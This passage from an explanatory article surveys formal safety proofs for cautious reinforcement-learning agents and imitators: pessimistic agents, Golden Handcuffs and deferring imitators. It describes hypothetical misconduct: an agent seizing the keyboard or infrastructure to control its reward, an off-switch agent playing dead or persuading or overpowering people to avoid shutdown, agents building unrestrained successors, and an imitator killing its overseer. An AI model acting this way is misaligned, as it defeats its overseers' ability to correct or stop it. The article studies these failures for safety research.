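Suppose w(μ) is 0.5 and c_E is 2^−20, or about one in a million. For a failure chance of at most 1 per cent, the designers need

1 − β ≤ 0.01 × 2^−20 × 0.5 ≈ 4.8 × 10^−9

So β has to be about 0.999999995, and the shortlist has to cover all but about 5 billionths of the agent's total belief.

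This example generously assumes a short exception for E. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit, a c_E of 2^−20 means that the exception adds only 20 bits to the program, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. Each further bit halves the permitted value of 1 − β, so a 100-bit exception would require a value of about 4 × 10^−33.

The other factor, w(μ), is easier to deal with. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the overseer could choose every action during an initial period, after which the agent would use its posterior weights as new prior weights. By then, w(μ) could be quite large. But this training doesn't change c_E, because no observation before E can distinguish μ from its copy.

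One setting of β protects against many events at once. For every event with a c_E of at least 2^−20, the protection can fail only if the weight of μ falls below the same level. If the weight stays above that level, the agent respects all of these precedents, so the 1 per cent risk of failure does not grow with the number of events. The designers therefore don't need a list of disasters, but they do need to know roughly how complex the worst ones are.

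The same mechanism makes the agent avoid harmless new events. "The agent takes its 1,024th action" is a simple event that has never happened before step 1,024, and at that step every action causes it. If the corresponding copy of the world is on the shortlist, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent has to ask for help. Once the overseer has acted and the usual reward has arrived, the agent can rule that copy out. The agent would also wait for its overseer in an emergency that called for something unprecedented.

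### Actions the overseer would never take

Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary called "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". Let E be the event that someone takes an action to which the overseer's policy gives zero probability in the current situation. By definition, the overseer never causes E. E has not happened before the first step, so by the theorem, the agent is unlikely to cause it then. The same reasoning applies to each later step if E has still not happened. The theorem limits the probability of failure over all steps together, so the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

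This corollary is weak because it excludes only actions that the human cleaner has exactly zero probability of taking. The robot could still unplug a server if the cleaner had even a one in a million chance of doing so. The main theorem is more useful here because it implies that if nobody has ever unplugged a server, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably not be the first, whatever the cleaner's exact probabilities are.

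But once the cleaner has unplugged a server, the theorem no longer limits how often the robot may do the same, because the event now has a precedent. Narrower events, such as unplugging two servers on one night, are still unprecedented, but they take longer to describe, so they need a higher β.

A further corollary is that, with the same probability as in the theorem, an unprecedented event in the permitted class cannot be useful to the agent as a means to reward. Any policy about to cause the event has a pessimistic value of 0 at that point. For example, suppose the robot has never covered its operators' camera. Covering it might allow the robot to earn more reward, but a sufficiently pessimistic robot would assign no value to doing so.

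### Whether the true world is among the models

The proof requires the true environment, μ, to be among the agent's world-models. Otherwise no μ keeps a high weight, and there may be no copy that matches the world up to the moment of disaster. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the set of models includes every environment that a computer program could simulate or approximate. Any practical agent would have a far smaller set, which is unlikely to include an exact model of an office building.

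*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a later paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), makes the same assumption. It studies a guardrail that would reject an action if a cautious but plausible theory gave it too high a chance of causing harm. Like the pessimistic agent, the guardrail depends on the true theory keeping enough posterior weight, and its harm bounds hold only if that theory has a positive prior weight.

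Bengio and colleagues also note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the weight concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This result does not directly apply to an agent that lives one continuous life, because its observations are not independent draws. Even when the draws are independent, the best available theory for predicting ordinary observations can still be wrong about a rare disaster.

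### Events that are hard to recognise

The agent's set of world-models must include the copy μ_E, which checks for E at every step. Cohen and Hutter therefore assume that the set contains every world-model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. The checks must fit within that limit too, so over the first t steps, each check may use only about 1/t of the total time allowed. If the time limit is any polynomial in t, with no limit on memory, E can be any event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

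Delayed harm is the difficult case. Suppose the robot leaves a heater running next to a stack of paper, and an hour later its sensors detect a fire. If E is "the sensors have detected a fire", then once the record shows this, every action the robot could take would cause E. Under the zero condition, control then passes to the overseer, whose next action counts as the cause, so the agent has complied with the theorem even though the building is on fire.

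Cohen's post offers a way around this problem, which is to treat "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause a fire with at least a certain probability" as the event. This event happens when the robot leaves the heater on. The theorem applies to it if a program can recognise it within the limits. But Cohen warns that it may belong to a harder complexity class than the fire, because recognising it requires predicting what will happen later.

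An event also has to be visible in the agent's record. If the robot saw the electricians who left the live cable under the carpet, "mops the corridor after electricians have visited" is an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot would leave that decision to the overseer. If it saw nothing unusual, its record looks the same as on any other night, so mopping has plenty of precedent.

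### Relying on the overseer

The theorem rules out a disaster only if the overseer does not cause it. As with Mentee, if the overseer has a small chance of causing one, every request for help adds a small risk, and the number of requests has no limit. The agent may also ask for help in difficult situations that it created. Ebtekar and Cohen discuss a similar problem for their 2026 agent and say researchers need to study whether overseers can avoid disasters in situations created by other policies' actions.

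As with Mentee, however, the overseer doesn't have to recognise danger, as long as they would not accidentally cause the disaster in question. Unlike Mentee, the pessimistic agent extends this protection to the steps where it chooses its own actions.

### Unlimited computation

Cohen and Hutter argue that making an agent cautious would be hard even with unlimited computing power, and their design nearly assumes such power. They give an algorithm that approximates the agent's behaviour to within a chosen error. The algorithm plans far enough ahead that later rewards are negligible, and it evaluates every history that could occur by then. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, it must plan 459 steps ahead. If each step has just eight possible combinations of action, observation and reward, that means evaluating more than 10^414 histories.

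A practical version would have to take shortcuts, and some obvious ones would remove the protection. In the example above, μ_E has a weight of about 5 × 10^−7. If an agent drew 10,000 world-models at random from its posterior and planned for the worst of them, it would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including μ_E, so it would usually behave as if the danger did not exist.

Cohen's post suggests searching for the worst case directly. An adversary would take the agent's plan and look for a simple world-model that fits past observations well but makes the plan turn out badly. Nobody has shown that the theorem would still hold with such a search. Cohen says one of the main reasons to doubt the approach is that there might be no workable approximation that keeps the safety results.

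### Tampering with reward

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its reward. Their example is the agent in Oxford, which cannot tell whether its reward measures the operators' satisfaction or is whatever number someone types. They add that an agent acting on the second hypothesis might do far more than take the keyboard, because securing lasting control of its reward could plausibly require controlling all existing infrastructure.

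A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses on its shortlist would judge the plan to take over the keyboard by the less favourable one. If reward measures satisfaction, the plan earns very little, because the operators would be unhappy about it. Doing the work well earns a good reward under both hypotheses, since satisfied operators type high numbers. This choice is like the one between the shortcut and the usual route.

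This argument requires much less pessimism than the theorem. The shortlist has to include the satisfaction hypothesis, but it doesn't need a special copy of the world for every possible disaster. Cohen's post suggests much lower values of β would be enough. The overseer's demonstrations would also help by making the shortlisted models roughly accurate about the effects of ordinary actions.

The weak point is the weight of the satisfaction hypothesis. "Whatever number someone types" may take far fewer bits to describe than "how satisfied the operators are". If so, the satisfaction hypothesis starts with a much smaller weight, and evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well will never make up the difference. If β were too low, the shortlist would then leave out the satisfaction hypothesis.

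Cohen and Hutter offer the argument as a reason to study pessimism and do not claim that it settles the matter. They note that they have presented a worrying informal argument and a reassuring one, and that a pessimist should take the worrying one more seriously and demand that the reassuring one be more rigorous.

The theorem provides a defence that does not depend on the satisfaction hypothesis. If the overseer never takes over the keyboard, taking it over is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid it. Cohen's thesis also presents pessimism as an answer to the danger that advanced agents will interfere with their own reward. The theorem is harder to apply to gradual tampering. If the overseer sometimes talks to the operators, then talking to them has a precedent, and the agent might use conversation to win higher ratings than its work deserves. The theorem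 would apply only to a more specific description of that behaviour, which would take more bits and so require a higher β.

### Whether a safe enough agent would be useful

A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act for itself, and Cohen concedes in the post that such an agent would almost certainly be less likely to outperform a human. Cohen did not know how useful the agent would be with a β high enough for people to be confident in its safety.

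In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, called it an underrated point that AI systems could avoid existential catastrophe by doing nothing drastic in new situations. Shah agreed that risk aversion is one way to achieve this. Uncertainty alone is not enough, as Shah illustrated with Inverse Reward Design, a method in which an agent infers what its designers meant by the reward they wrote down. When such an agent first meets lava, it is unsure whether lava is good or bad. Its average estimate can still be neutral, so it avoids the lava only if it also plans for bad outcomes.

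Shah mainly doubted whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Critics have raised the same doubt about impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. The case of the 1,024th action supports Shah's doubt, because the pessimistic agent cannot tell a harmless new action from a disastrous one.

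Shah added that an agent with a safe value of β might always defer to its overseer. The second performance result rules out deferring forever, because the probability that the agent defers tends to zero for any β below 1. Shah's concern still stands in practice, because the result doesn't give a rate at which this probability falls. The agent could keep deferring for longer than anyone would be willing to run it.

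## Proofs about an agent that has learned to expect high reward

The proofs about the 2020 agent give no upper limit on how long it will take to match its overseer. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler design with such limits. Their agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, but it assigns some probability to rewards far below any it will ever receive. They call it Golden Handcuffs, after pay deals so generous that an employee won't risk leaving.

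### A much lower floor for reward

True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models may predict any reward between −L and 1, where L is a large number the designers choose. Once the agent has earned high rewards for a long time, its world-models can predict only a small gain from a new plan but may predict a very large loss.

Suppose the cleaning robot's usual route has a value of 0.6. A shortcut through the server room would earn a reward of 1 at every step, but the robot thinks there is a probability p that it leads to a reward of −L forever. The shortcut's expected value is then

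(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

If the worst conceivable reward were 0, the robot would take the shortcut whenever p was below 40 per cent. With L at 999, it takes the shortcut only if p is below 0.04 per cent.

The designers could get the same effect by leaving the agent's beliefs unchanged and compressing the true rewards into the top of the range. If L is 999, they would give rewards between 0.999 and 1 to an agent that considers any reward from 0 to 1 possible.

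### When an overseer takes over

The agent has one or more overseers, who can be people or trusted programs. At each step, unless an overseer is in the middle of a longer stretch of control, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the highest expected value that any policy could achieve. If this is −1 or less, an overseer chooses the next action. This rule is the safety trigger.
2. With probability η(t) = t^(−1/3), where t is the number of the step, it picks an overseer at random and hands over control for H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
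3. If neither rule applies, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

In what follows, "the optimiser" means the part of the agent that acts under the third rule.

True values are never below 0, so an agent that predicts a value of −1 gives real weight to rewards worse than any it has seen. If it assigns a probability of 2/(L + 1) to a world-model in which every future reward is −L, even an otherwise perfect plan has a predicted value of −1. If L is 999, this probability is 0.2 per cent.

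The random stretches let the agent learn what its overseers know. Mentee decides when to ask by calculating how much it expects to learn, whereas this agent follows a fixed timetable. The stretches grow longer over time so that the rewards after they end, which the agent does not see, matter less and less.

### Stopping complexity

To prove that the safety trigger works, Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of how new a situation is. They use stopping complexity, which comes from work by Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic (2017) and by Mikhail Andreev and colleagues (2018). The description length of the agent's whole record would be unsuitable, because a million camera images take many bits to describe even when nothing unusual has happened.

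The stopping complexity of the present moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's record from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts exactly at that moment without looking ahead.

Low stopping complexity means high novelty. If an electrician has just appeared in the building for the first time, the program can be "halt when an electrician appears". On an ordinary night, nothing in the record distinguishes the moment from earlier ones, so the program may have to count actions, as in "halt at action 7,340,216". A number of that size takes about 23 bits, plus some overhead.

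A program can always stop at step t by counting to t, so the stopping complexity at step t is never much more than log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t. This bound is low early in the agent's life, when every moment is novel.

The theorem uses a related quantity, the stopping probability, which is the sum of 2^−length over all programs that halt at the present moment. It is high when a short program halts then. Along any single history, the stopping probabilities at all moments add up to less than 1, so only a limited number of moments can be highly novel.

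### Why the optimiser is never first

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem states that, for some constant c, the safety trigger applies whenever the stopping probability of the current history is at least c/(L + 1). When the optimiser acts, the stopping probability of the history extended by its action stays below this threshold.

The proof again relies on imaginary worlds that match the past and turn bad at the decisive moment:

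1. Take any world-model that fits the record so far, and any program that halts at the present moment. A short piece of code can combine them into a new world-model. It runs the original while the halting program reads along, and once that program halts, it pays −L forever.
2. The combined world-models predict the past exactly as well as the originals. Their share of the agent's total belief is therefore at least 2^−m times the stopping probability, where m is the length of the combining code in bits. Ordinary experience can't reduce this share below that level.
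3. The value of even the best plan is then at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^−m × the stopping probability. If the stopping probability is at least 2^(m+1)/(L + 1), this is −1 or less, and an overseer takes over.

The same calculation applies when the next action is added to the history. If the optimiser is acting, its best action has a value above −1, so this action cannot lead to such a novel history.

In the 2020 proof, only the true environment has a copy that guards against the event, and a run of misleading observations can reduce the weight of both, so the theorem's guarantee has a chance of failure. In the new proof, every world-model has its own bad copies, so their share of the total belief doesn't depend on the true environment's weight. The new result holds with certainty, and its proof does not assume that the true environment is among the world-models.

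A corollary applies this to events. Let E be an event that some program can always recognise, answering yes or no for any record, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimiser never triggers E until an overseer has done so. C is a constant that does not depend on E, L or the history.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L the designers need. With an L of 2^30, or about a billion, the corollary covers descriptions of at most 30 − C bits. Even if C were 0, that would be less than four characters of ordinary text. A 100-bit description requires an L above 10^30.

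The protection does not end the first time an overseer triggers E, because "E for the nth time" takes only slightly more bits to describe than E. The optimiser can cause the nth occurrence only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

Suppose E is "someone unplugs a server", and L is 1,024 times the minimum for that event. The overseers would then have to unplug servers 37 times before the optimiser could do it once.

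The same formula implies a long initial period in which the agent cannot act for itself. "Someone takes an action" is a very simple event that happens at every step. If K(E) and C totaled 10 bits for this event, an agent with an L of 2^30 could not act for itself during roughly its first 6,500 steps.

The theorem also covers novel events that the agent did not directly cause. If the robot's sensors detect a fire for the first time and the event is simple enough, an overseer chooses the next action and can put out the fire or shut the robot down. But as with the 2020 agent, this may be too late if the robot left the heater on an hour earlier.

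If the overseers are short programs, the corollary also implies that the optimiser will not take any action to which they all give zero probability. A human cleaner is not a short program, so the L required would be astronomically large. With several overseers, the bound excludes only actions that they would all avoid, so adding a reckless overseer weakens it.

### Catching up with the best overseer

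Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem assumes that the true environment is among the world-models, with prior weight w_μ, and that true rewards are never negative. At each step, it compares the agent's value with that of the best overseer, excluding overseers whom the agent almost never selects.

For any small positive number ε, the expected number of steps among the first T at which the best overseer would outperform the agent by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The expected share of such steps therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows.

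The exponent comes from a trade-off between exploring less and learning faster. Suppose the agent starts a random stretch with probability t^(−a) at step t. It then explores for about T^(1 − a) steps in total, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Each of these steps counts as a complete loss in the proof, since a randomly chosen overseer may be a poor one. Exploring less often slows the agent's learning about what the overseers can do, which adds about T^(2a) to the bound. The two terms grow at the same rate when 1 − a = 2a, so a is 1/3 and both terms are of order T^(2/3). If a were 1/2, the learning term would grow as fast as T, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

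Ebtekar and Cohen call this result a regret bound, but it is weaker than a bound on the total reward the agent has lost since the start. Like the theorems about Mentee and the 2020 agent, it compares the agent with an overseer who starts from the agent's current position, so it does not count the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

The theorem also limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, and squaring makes small shortfalls count for less. For the unsquared shortfalls, it implies only that the sum is at most about T^(5/6), which still grows more slowly than T.

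### What the guarantees cost

With a discount factor of 0.99, the random stretches alone require the overseers to act often for a very long time. Around step one million, the agent starts a stretch with probability 1 per cent at each step, and each stretch lasts about 230 steps. The optimiser acts for about 100 steps between stretches, so the overseers act about 70 per cent of the time. Around step 10^12, the stretches last about 460 steps with about 10,000 steps between them, so the overseers act about 4 per cent of the time. At ten steps a second, the agent reaches step one million after a little more than a day and step 10^12 after about 3,000 years.

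The safety trigger adds further requests. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which it applies, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w_μ)

The proof bounds how often the agent can wrongly expect negative rewards. Whenever the agent assigns some probability to a negative reward and none arrives, the world-models that predicted one lose weight to the true environment. The probabilities that the agent assigns, before each step, to a negative reward at that step therefore have an expected sum of at most ln(1/w_μ). The predicted value can fall to −1 only if the agent assigns negative rewards an average probability of at least 1/L over its planning horizon, so the trigger can apply only a limited number of times.

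The proof uses predictions about the near future because confidence about the whole future can grow incomputably slowly.

If L is 2^30 and w_μ is 2^−100, the limit is about 7 × 10^12 steps, or more than 20,000 years at ten steps a second. This is an upper bound, so the actual number could be far smaller. This value of w_μ is generous because it assumes that a program of about 100 bits can describe the whole environment. But a longer program would raise the limit only in proportion to its length, whereas each extra bit in the description of E doubles the limit.

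The bound on performance takes much longer to become useful. Its main term is

4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w_μ) × T^(2/3)

for an agent with a single overseer. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum can never exceed T. With the same L and w_μ, the theorem's limit is below T only after about 3 × 10^61 steps. Each further doubling of L multiplies that time by about 64. Here too, the agent might in fact catch up much sooner, but the theorem gives no assurance that it will.

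### Comparison with the 2020 agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent is much simpler than the 2020 agent. Its pessimism comes from the range of rewards, and it uses a single threshold to determine when caution requires an overseer. It doesn't need a shortlist of world-models, a search for the worst case, or hypotheses about the overseer's policy.

The performance results are also stronger. Cohen and Hutter compared their agent with one overseer and proved only what happens in the limit. Ebtekar and Cohen give rates and allow for several overseers. They also show that the expected number of requests for help made for safety is finite, whereas Cohen and Hutter's 2020 proofs do not rule out infinitely many requests.

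The safety bound is tighter because it doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. Suppose the exception for E adds 20 bits and the true environment has a prior weight of 2^−100. For a failure chance of 1 per cent, the 2020 theorem requires 1 − β to be about 8 × 10^−39. If K(E) is also 20, Golden Handcuffs needs an L of about a million times 2^C. In practice, an initial period of training by the overseer would narrow this gap.

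The new corollary also covers every event that a program can recognise, without the 2020 theorem's limits on time and memory. But this generality requires the optimiser to use Solomonoff's full mixture, which is uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the 2020 method of restricting the world-models would avoid this problem but would still be very slow.

### Replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one

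Ebtekar and Cohen hope that large neural networks, which also favour simple patterns, could stand in for the ideal predictor. They ran no experiments, and they say only experiments can show whether some value of L makes the agent both safe and useful.

In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (October 2026), Suwandi examined how replacing the ideal model with a learned one affects the decision to defer. The analysis assumes that the agent plans over a fixed number of steps and that the learned model was close to the ideal mixture, on average, during training. Let b bound the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any outcome, under any policy the agent considers. Because returns span a range of width L + 1, the learned model's estimate of a plan's value can be wrong by up to (L + 1)b. To be sure of deferring whenever the ideal agent would, the agent using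 the learned model has to raise its threshold by that amount.

With an L of 2^30, this safety margin allows almost no error in the learned model. No plan can have a value above 1, so if b is at least 2/(L + 1), about 2 in a billion, the threshold rises from −1 to at least 1 and the agent always defers. By Suwandi's formula, b is below that level only if the KL divergence between the ideal and the learned model is below about 10^−17 bits per training episode. An agent with a less accurate model might still defer at the right moments, but this proof would not guarantee it.

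An average over training can also hide large errors in rare situations. If training reaches a certain history with probability p, the divergence from that point on can be up to 1/p times the average, which is a million times the average for a one-in-a-million history. Suwandi proves that this factor is unavoidable. This is a serious problem for Golden Handcuffs because the safety trigger matters most in novel situations, where training data is scarcest.

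A learned agent that defers at exactly the right moments can still be unsafe when it doesn't defer. One of Suwandi's examples has two equally likely worlds and two actions. Action 0 earns a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and action 1 does the reverse. The ideal agent values both actions at one half and breaks the tie by taking action 0. The learned model's estimate for action 1 is very slightly higher, so the learned agent takes action 1. Neither agent defers, but in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails, however small the model's error is.

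Suwandi notes that this does not contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorems, which concern an ideal agent. But it means an approximate version would need a separate proof that its actions between requests are safe.

### Overseers who inherit unfamiliar situations

Like the 2020 theorem, the new corollary rules out a disaster only if the overseers never cause it, even in situations that other policies created.

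A person's safety record comes from situations that their own habits lead to. Suppose the optimiser has moved furniture to reach more of the floor. Each move has precedents, but together they leave a tall cabinet leaning against a door. A cleaner who would never have created this situation now has to act in it, and might open the door. Under the corollary, the optimiser avoids new situations that are simple to describe, but this one may take so many bits to describe that the optimiser can still create it.

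The timetable for handing over control can create such situations. The safety trigger gives an overseer control for only one step before the agent checks again. A random stretch of overseer control ends after a set number of steps, even if the overseer is halfway through a job. For example, an overseer who has switched off an alarm to test it may lose control before switching it back on.

Small risks also accumulate, as they do with Mentee, because the random stretches never stop. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof allows up to about 7 × 10^10 steps of random overseer control in the first 10^12 steps. An overseer who caused one disaster every billion steps could cause about 70 disasters in that time.

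### Successors without the restraint

The optimiser plans as if no overseer will ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to a proposed agent with an off switch, which would plan as if the switch did nothing and so would have no direct reason to protect the switch. If such an agent learns that its operators expect the switch to work and will scrap the agent otherwise, it might "play dead" whenever someone presses the switch. Since playing dead would reduce its reward, it might also try to persuade people not to press the switch, or gain enough power to prevent them.

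Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because the agent's own predictions trigger the handover to the overseer, who can then redirect the agent or shut it down. But they leave open the problem that the agent might build another agent that lacks the restraint. An overseer who later took control of the original might have no power over the successor.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar danger inside a single agent. An agent may start other optimisers as part of its own calculations, deliberately or by accident, and these can cause trouble if they are powerful and have different goals.

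The corollary would prevent the optimiser from being the first to build an unrestrained successor if a short program could detect when one was being built. But no program can work out what every other program will do. An overseer who writes and runs software as part of the job also sets a precedent for each step of building one. Once a successor is running, the theorem does not limit its actions, because they are not the optimiser's.

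## Proofs about an imitator that acts only when its models of the overseer agree

The 2020 agent and Golden Handcuffs both pursue reward, so their safety depends on ruling out harmful ways of earning it. An imitator instead tries to choose each action with the same probability as its overseer would. If it succeeds, it is as safe as the overseer, but the hard part is acting safely while it is still learning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that acts on its own only to the extent that its plausible models of the overseer agree, and otherwise asks for help.

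### Imitation without restarts

A small error can put an imitator in a situation its overseer was never in, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to err again. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in which the guarantee for a simple imitator worsens with the square of the task's length.

Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the task restarts, but many jobs cannot be restarted. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might need.

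The new imitator therefore learns during a single continuous run and can call on its overseer at any step. According to Cohen's thesis, nobody had previously shown that an imitation learner exists for environments that never reset.

### Choosing one action

Like the 2020 agent, the imitator keeps a countable set of overseer-models, but it needs no world-models. At each step it does the following:

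1. It ranks the overseer-models by posterior weight.
2. It shortlists every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The designers choose α, a small positive number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, called θ, it asks for help.

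A smaller α makes the shortlist longer and the imitator more cautious. The list can never contain more than 1/α models.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two models of the human cleaner and can take three actions:

| | Mop | Vacuum | Unplug a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B (weight 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Robot acting on its own | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

With α at 0.1, model B needs a weight of at least 0.1 to be on the list, so both models are on it. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, so the robot asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. A robot that followed the Bayes mixture would unplug a server with probability 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. The cautious robot never does so on its own while model A is on the list.

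If the robot asks and the cleaner mops, model A's weight rises from 0.70 to 0.49/0.64, or about 0.77. If the cleaner vacuums, the weights stay the same, because both models gave that action the same probability. If the cleaner unplugs a server, model A's weight drops to zero.

### Keeping the true overseer on the list

As long as the overseer's true policy is on the shortlist, the lowest probability that any listed policy gives an action cannot exceed the overseer's, so the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the overseer would be. The 2020 agent has no such bound on low-probability actions. Even after the cleaner has unplugged a server, the imitator's own chance of doing so stays at or below the cleaner's.

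Let w be the prior weight of the overseer's true policy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true policy stays on the list for the imitator's whole lifetime with probability at least

1 − α/w

This follows from the martingale argument in the 2020 proof, by which the chance that the true policy's weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. A model with a weight of α or more is always on the list, because the combined weight in step 2 cannot exceed 1. If α is a thousandth of w, the true policy stays on the list with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

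While it does, θ also measures how inaccurate the imitation is. In the example, if model A is true, the robot's own probabilities are lower than the cleaner's by a total of 0.2, which equals the probability of a request. So as requests become rare, the imitator's own choices converge to the overseer's.

### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked for help would copy its overseer perfectly and be useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore also limit the requests. If the overseer's true policy is among the models, the sum of θ³ over all steps has an expected value of at most

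S = (number of actions) × (1/α³) × (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, θ must tend to zero. The expected number of requests in the first T steps is therefore at most S^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is a shrinking share of T. The total number of requests can still be infinite. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps and never stop asking, even though the cubes of those probabilities add up to only about 2.6.

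The theorem has a cube because the imitator sees the overseer act only when it asks. If it saw the overseer act at every step, the squared disagreements among its shortlisted models would have a finite expected sum. Because it asks with probability θ, the theorem instead limits the expected sum of θ × θ².

### From single actions to whole lifetimes

The purpose of matching the overseer's actions is to make events unfold much as they would have under the overseer. To prove anything about events, Cohen and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that neither the environment nor the overseer reacts to who chose an action. An office would be unfair if its staff let a human mop the floor but pressed a robot's emergency stop when it did the same.

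In a fair world, with the true overseer on the list, requests can make an action slightly more likely than it would be under the overseer alone. In the example, if model A is true, someone vacuums with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, compared with 0.3 for the cleaner alone. In general, an action becomes at most 1 + θ times as likely. These factors multiply over many steps. If θ were always 0.01 for 500 steps, no course of events would become more than 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely. A disaster with a one in a million chance under the overseer alone would then have at most about a 1 in 7,000 chance.

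The same factors bound the KL divergence of the imitator's history from the overseer's. When α is far below w, the bound for the first t steps is about S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) nats. The average divergence per step tends to zero, but the total can keep growing, and a large total can allow a rare disaster.

Cohen and colleagues wanted a theorem about rare disasters in particular, because earlier proofs assumed a limit on how bad an outcome could be. They argue that in a world that humans largely govern, people keep truly devastating events well below a 1 per cent chance, so an event the overseer makes extremely unlikely may be extremely bad. Let p be the probability of some event in the first t steps if the overseer acts throughout. Let x be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true overseer stays on the list. The proof shows that

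p ≥ x × exp(−(t² × S / x)^(1/3))

For very small p, this limits x to roughly t² × S / (ln(1/p))³. The limit is polylogarithmic, meaning it shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of 1/p, so squaring p, for example from 10^−1,000,000 to 10^−2,000,000, divides it by only about eight.

Even in a tiny problem, the theorem constrains only extremely improbable events. With two actions, a w of 0.5, an α of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, S is 1.2 × 10^8. The inequality then rules out nothing unless p is below about 10^−21,000, and it limits x to 1 per cent only if p is below about 10^−99,000. The designers would also have to add the 2 per cent chance that the true overseer leaves the list.

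The theorem is so weak because it limits requests only on average over all the imitator's possible histories. A rare disaster could happen in those histories where the imitator keeps making requests for unusually long, so that many factors of 1 + θ multiply together. The rarer the event, the more the average limit allows for such cases. The only exceptions are events that the overseer would never cause. For these, p is 0, so x is also 0, and the imitator's whole risk is α/w.

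### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where the overseer recommends restaurants to three clients. When a client calls, the overseer makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. That gives 16 possible recommendations, plus doing nothing when nobody calls. For each client and each choice, the overseer says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities, there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible overseers, and the imitator had a model of each.

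A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

With α at 10^−14, the imitator made an average of 487 requests to the overseer per run, plus or minus 53, over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. No client left during any of the runs. Clients call at three steps in eight, so the overseer handled about 4 per cent of the calls.

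At step 1,000 of one run, the overseer had a 22 per cent chance of making a certain recommendation to the second client. The shortlisted models' estimates ranged from 11 to 44 per cent, so the imitator cautiously used the lowest. It did so even though that estimate came from a model with only about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

If all the models start with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10^50. The cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768, so the theorem doesn't limit requests in a run of this length. The safety result is more informative, because it limits the chance that the true overseer ever leaves the list to about 5 in a billion.

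The designers could raise α to 10^−9 and keep that chance near 0.05 per cent, but S would still be about 2 × 10^35. The gap exists mainly because the theorem must hold for the worst possible set of models. In the travel agency, every answer from the overseer is evidence about four probabilities at once, so it counts against a large share of the models. The simulation therefore shows that the imitator can learn quickly when its models are easy to tell apart. One of the imitator's models was exactly right, so the simulation offers no evidence about an overseer who matches none of them.

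### The overseer's prior weight

Designers have to set α well below w, but they don't know w, because they would not need an imitator if they knew the overseer's policy. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w.

An α that is too high can be disastrous. Cohen announced the paper in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In the online debate that followed in February 2021, Koen Holtman imagined 10 billion overseer-models. All but the true one copy the overseer perfectly until the overseer is distracted, then predict an action that kills the overseer. Cohen replied that a small enough α can make the probability that the true policy always stays on the shortlist as high as the designers wish. Holtman then considered the case where all the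 models have equal weight. If α is 10^−4, the shortlist has room for only 10,000 models and almost certainly lacks the true one, so the imitator kills the overseer. If α is 10^−11, all 10 billion are on the list, and the imitator asks the overseer instead of acting because the true model disagrees with the others.

Holtman added that after the killing, every request would go unanswered. The imitator would then learn to copy an overseer who does nothing, and in that sense it would still converge.

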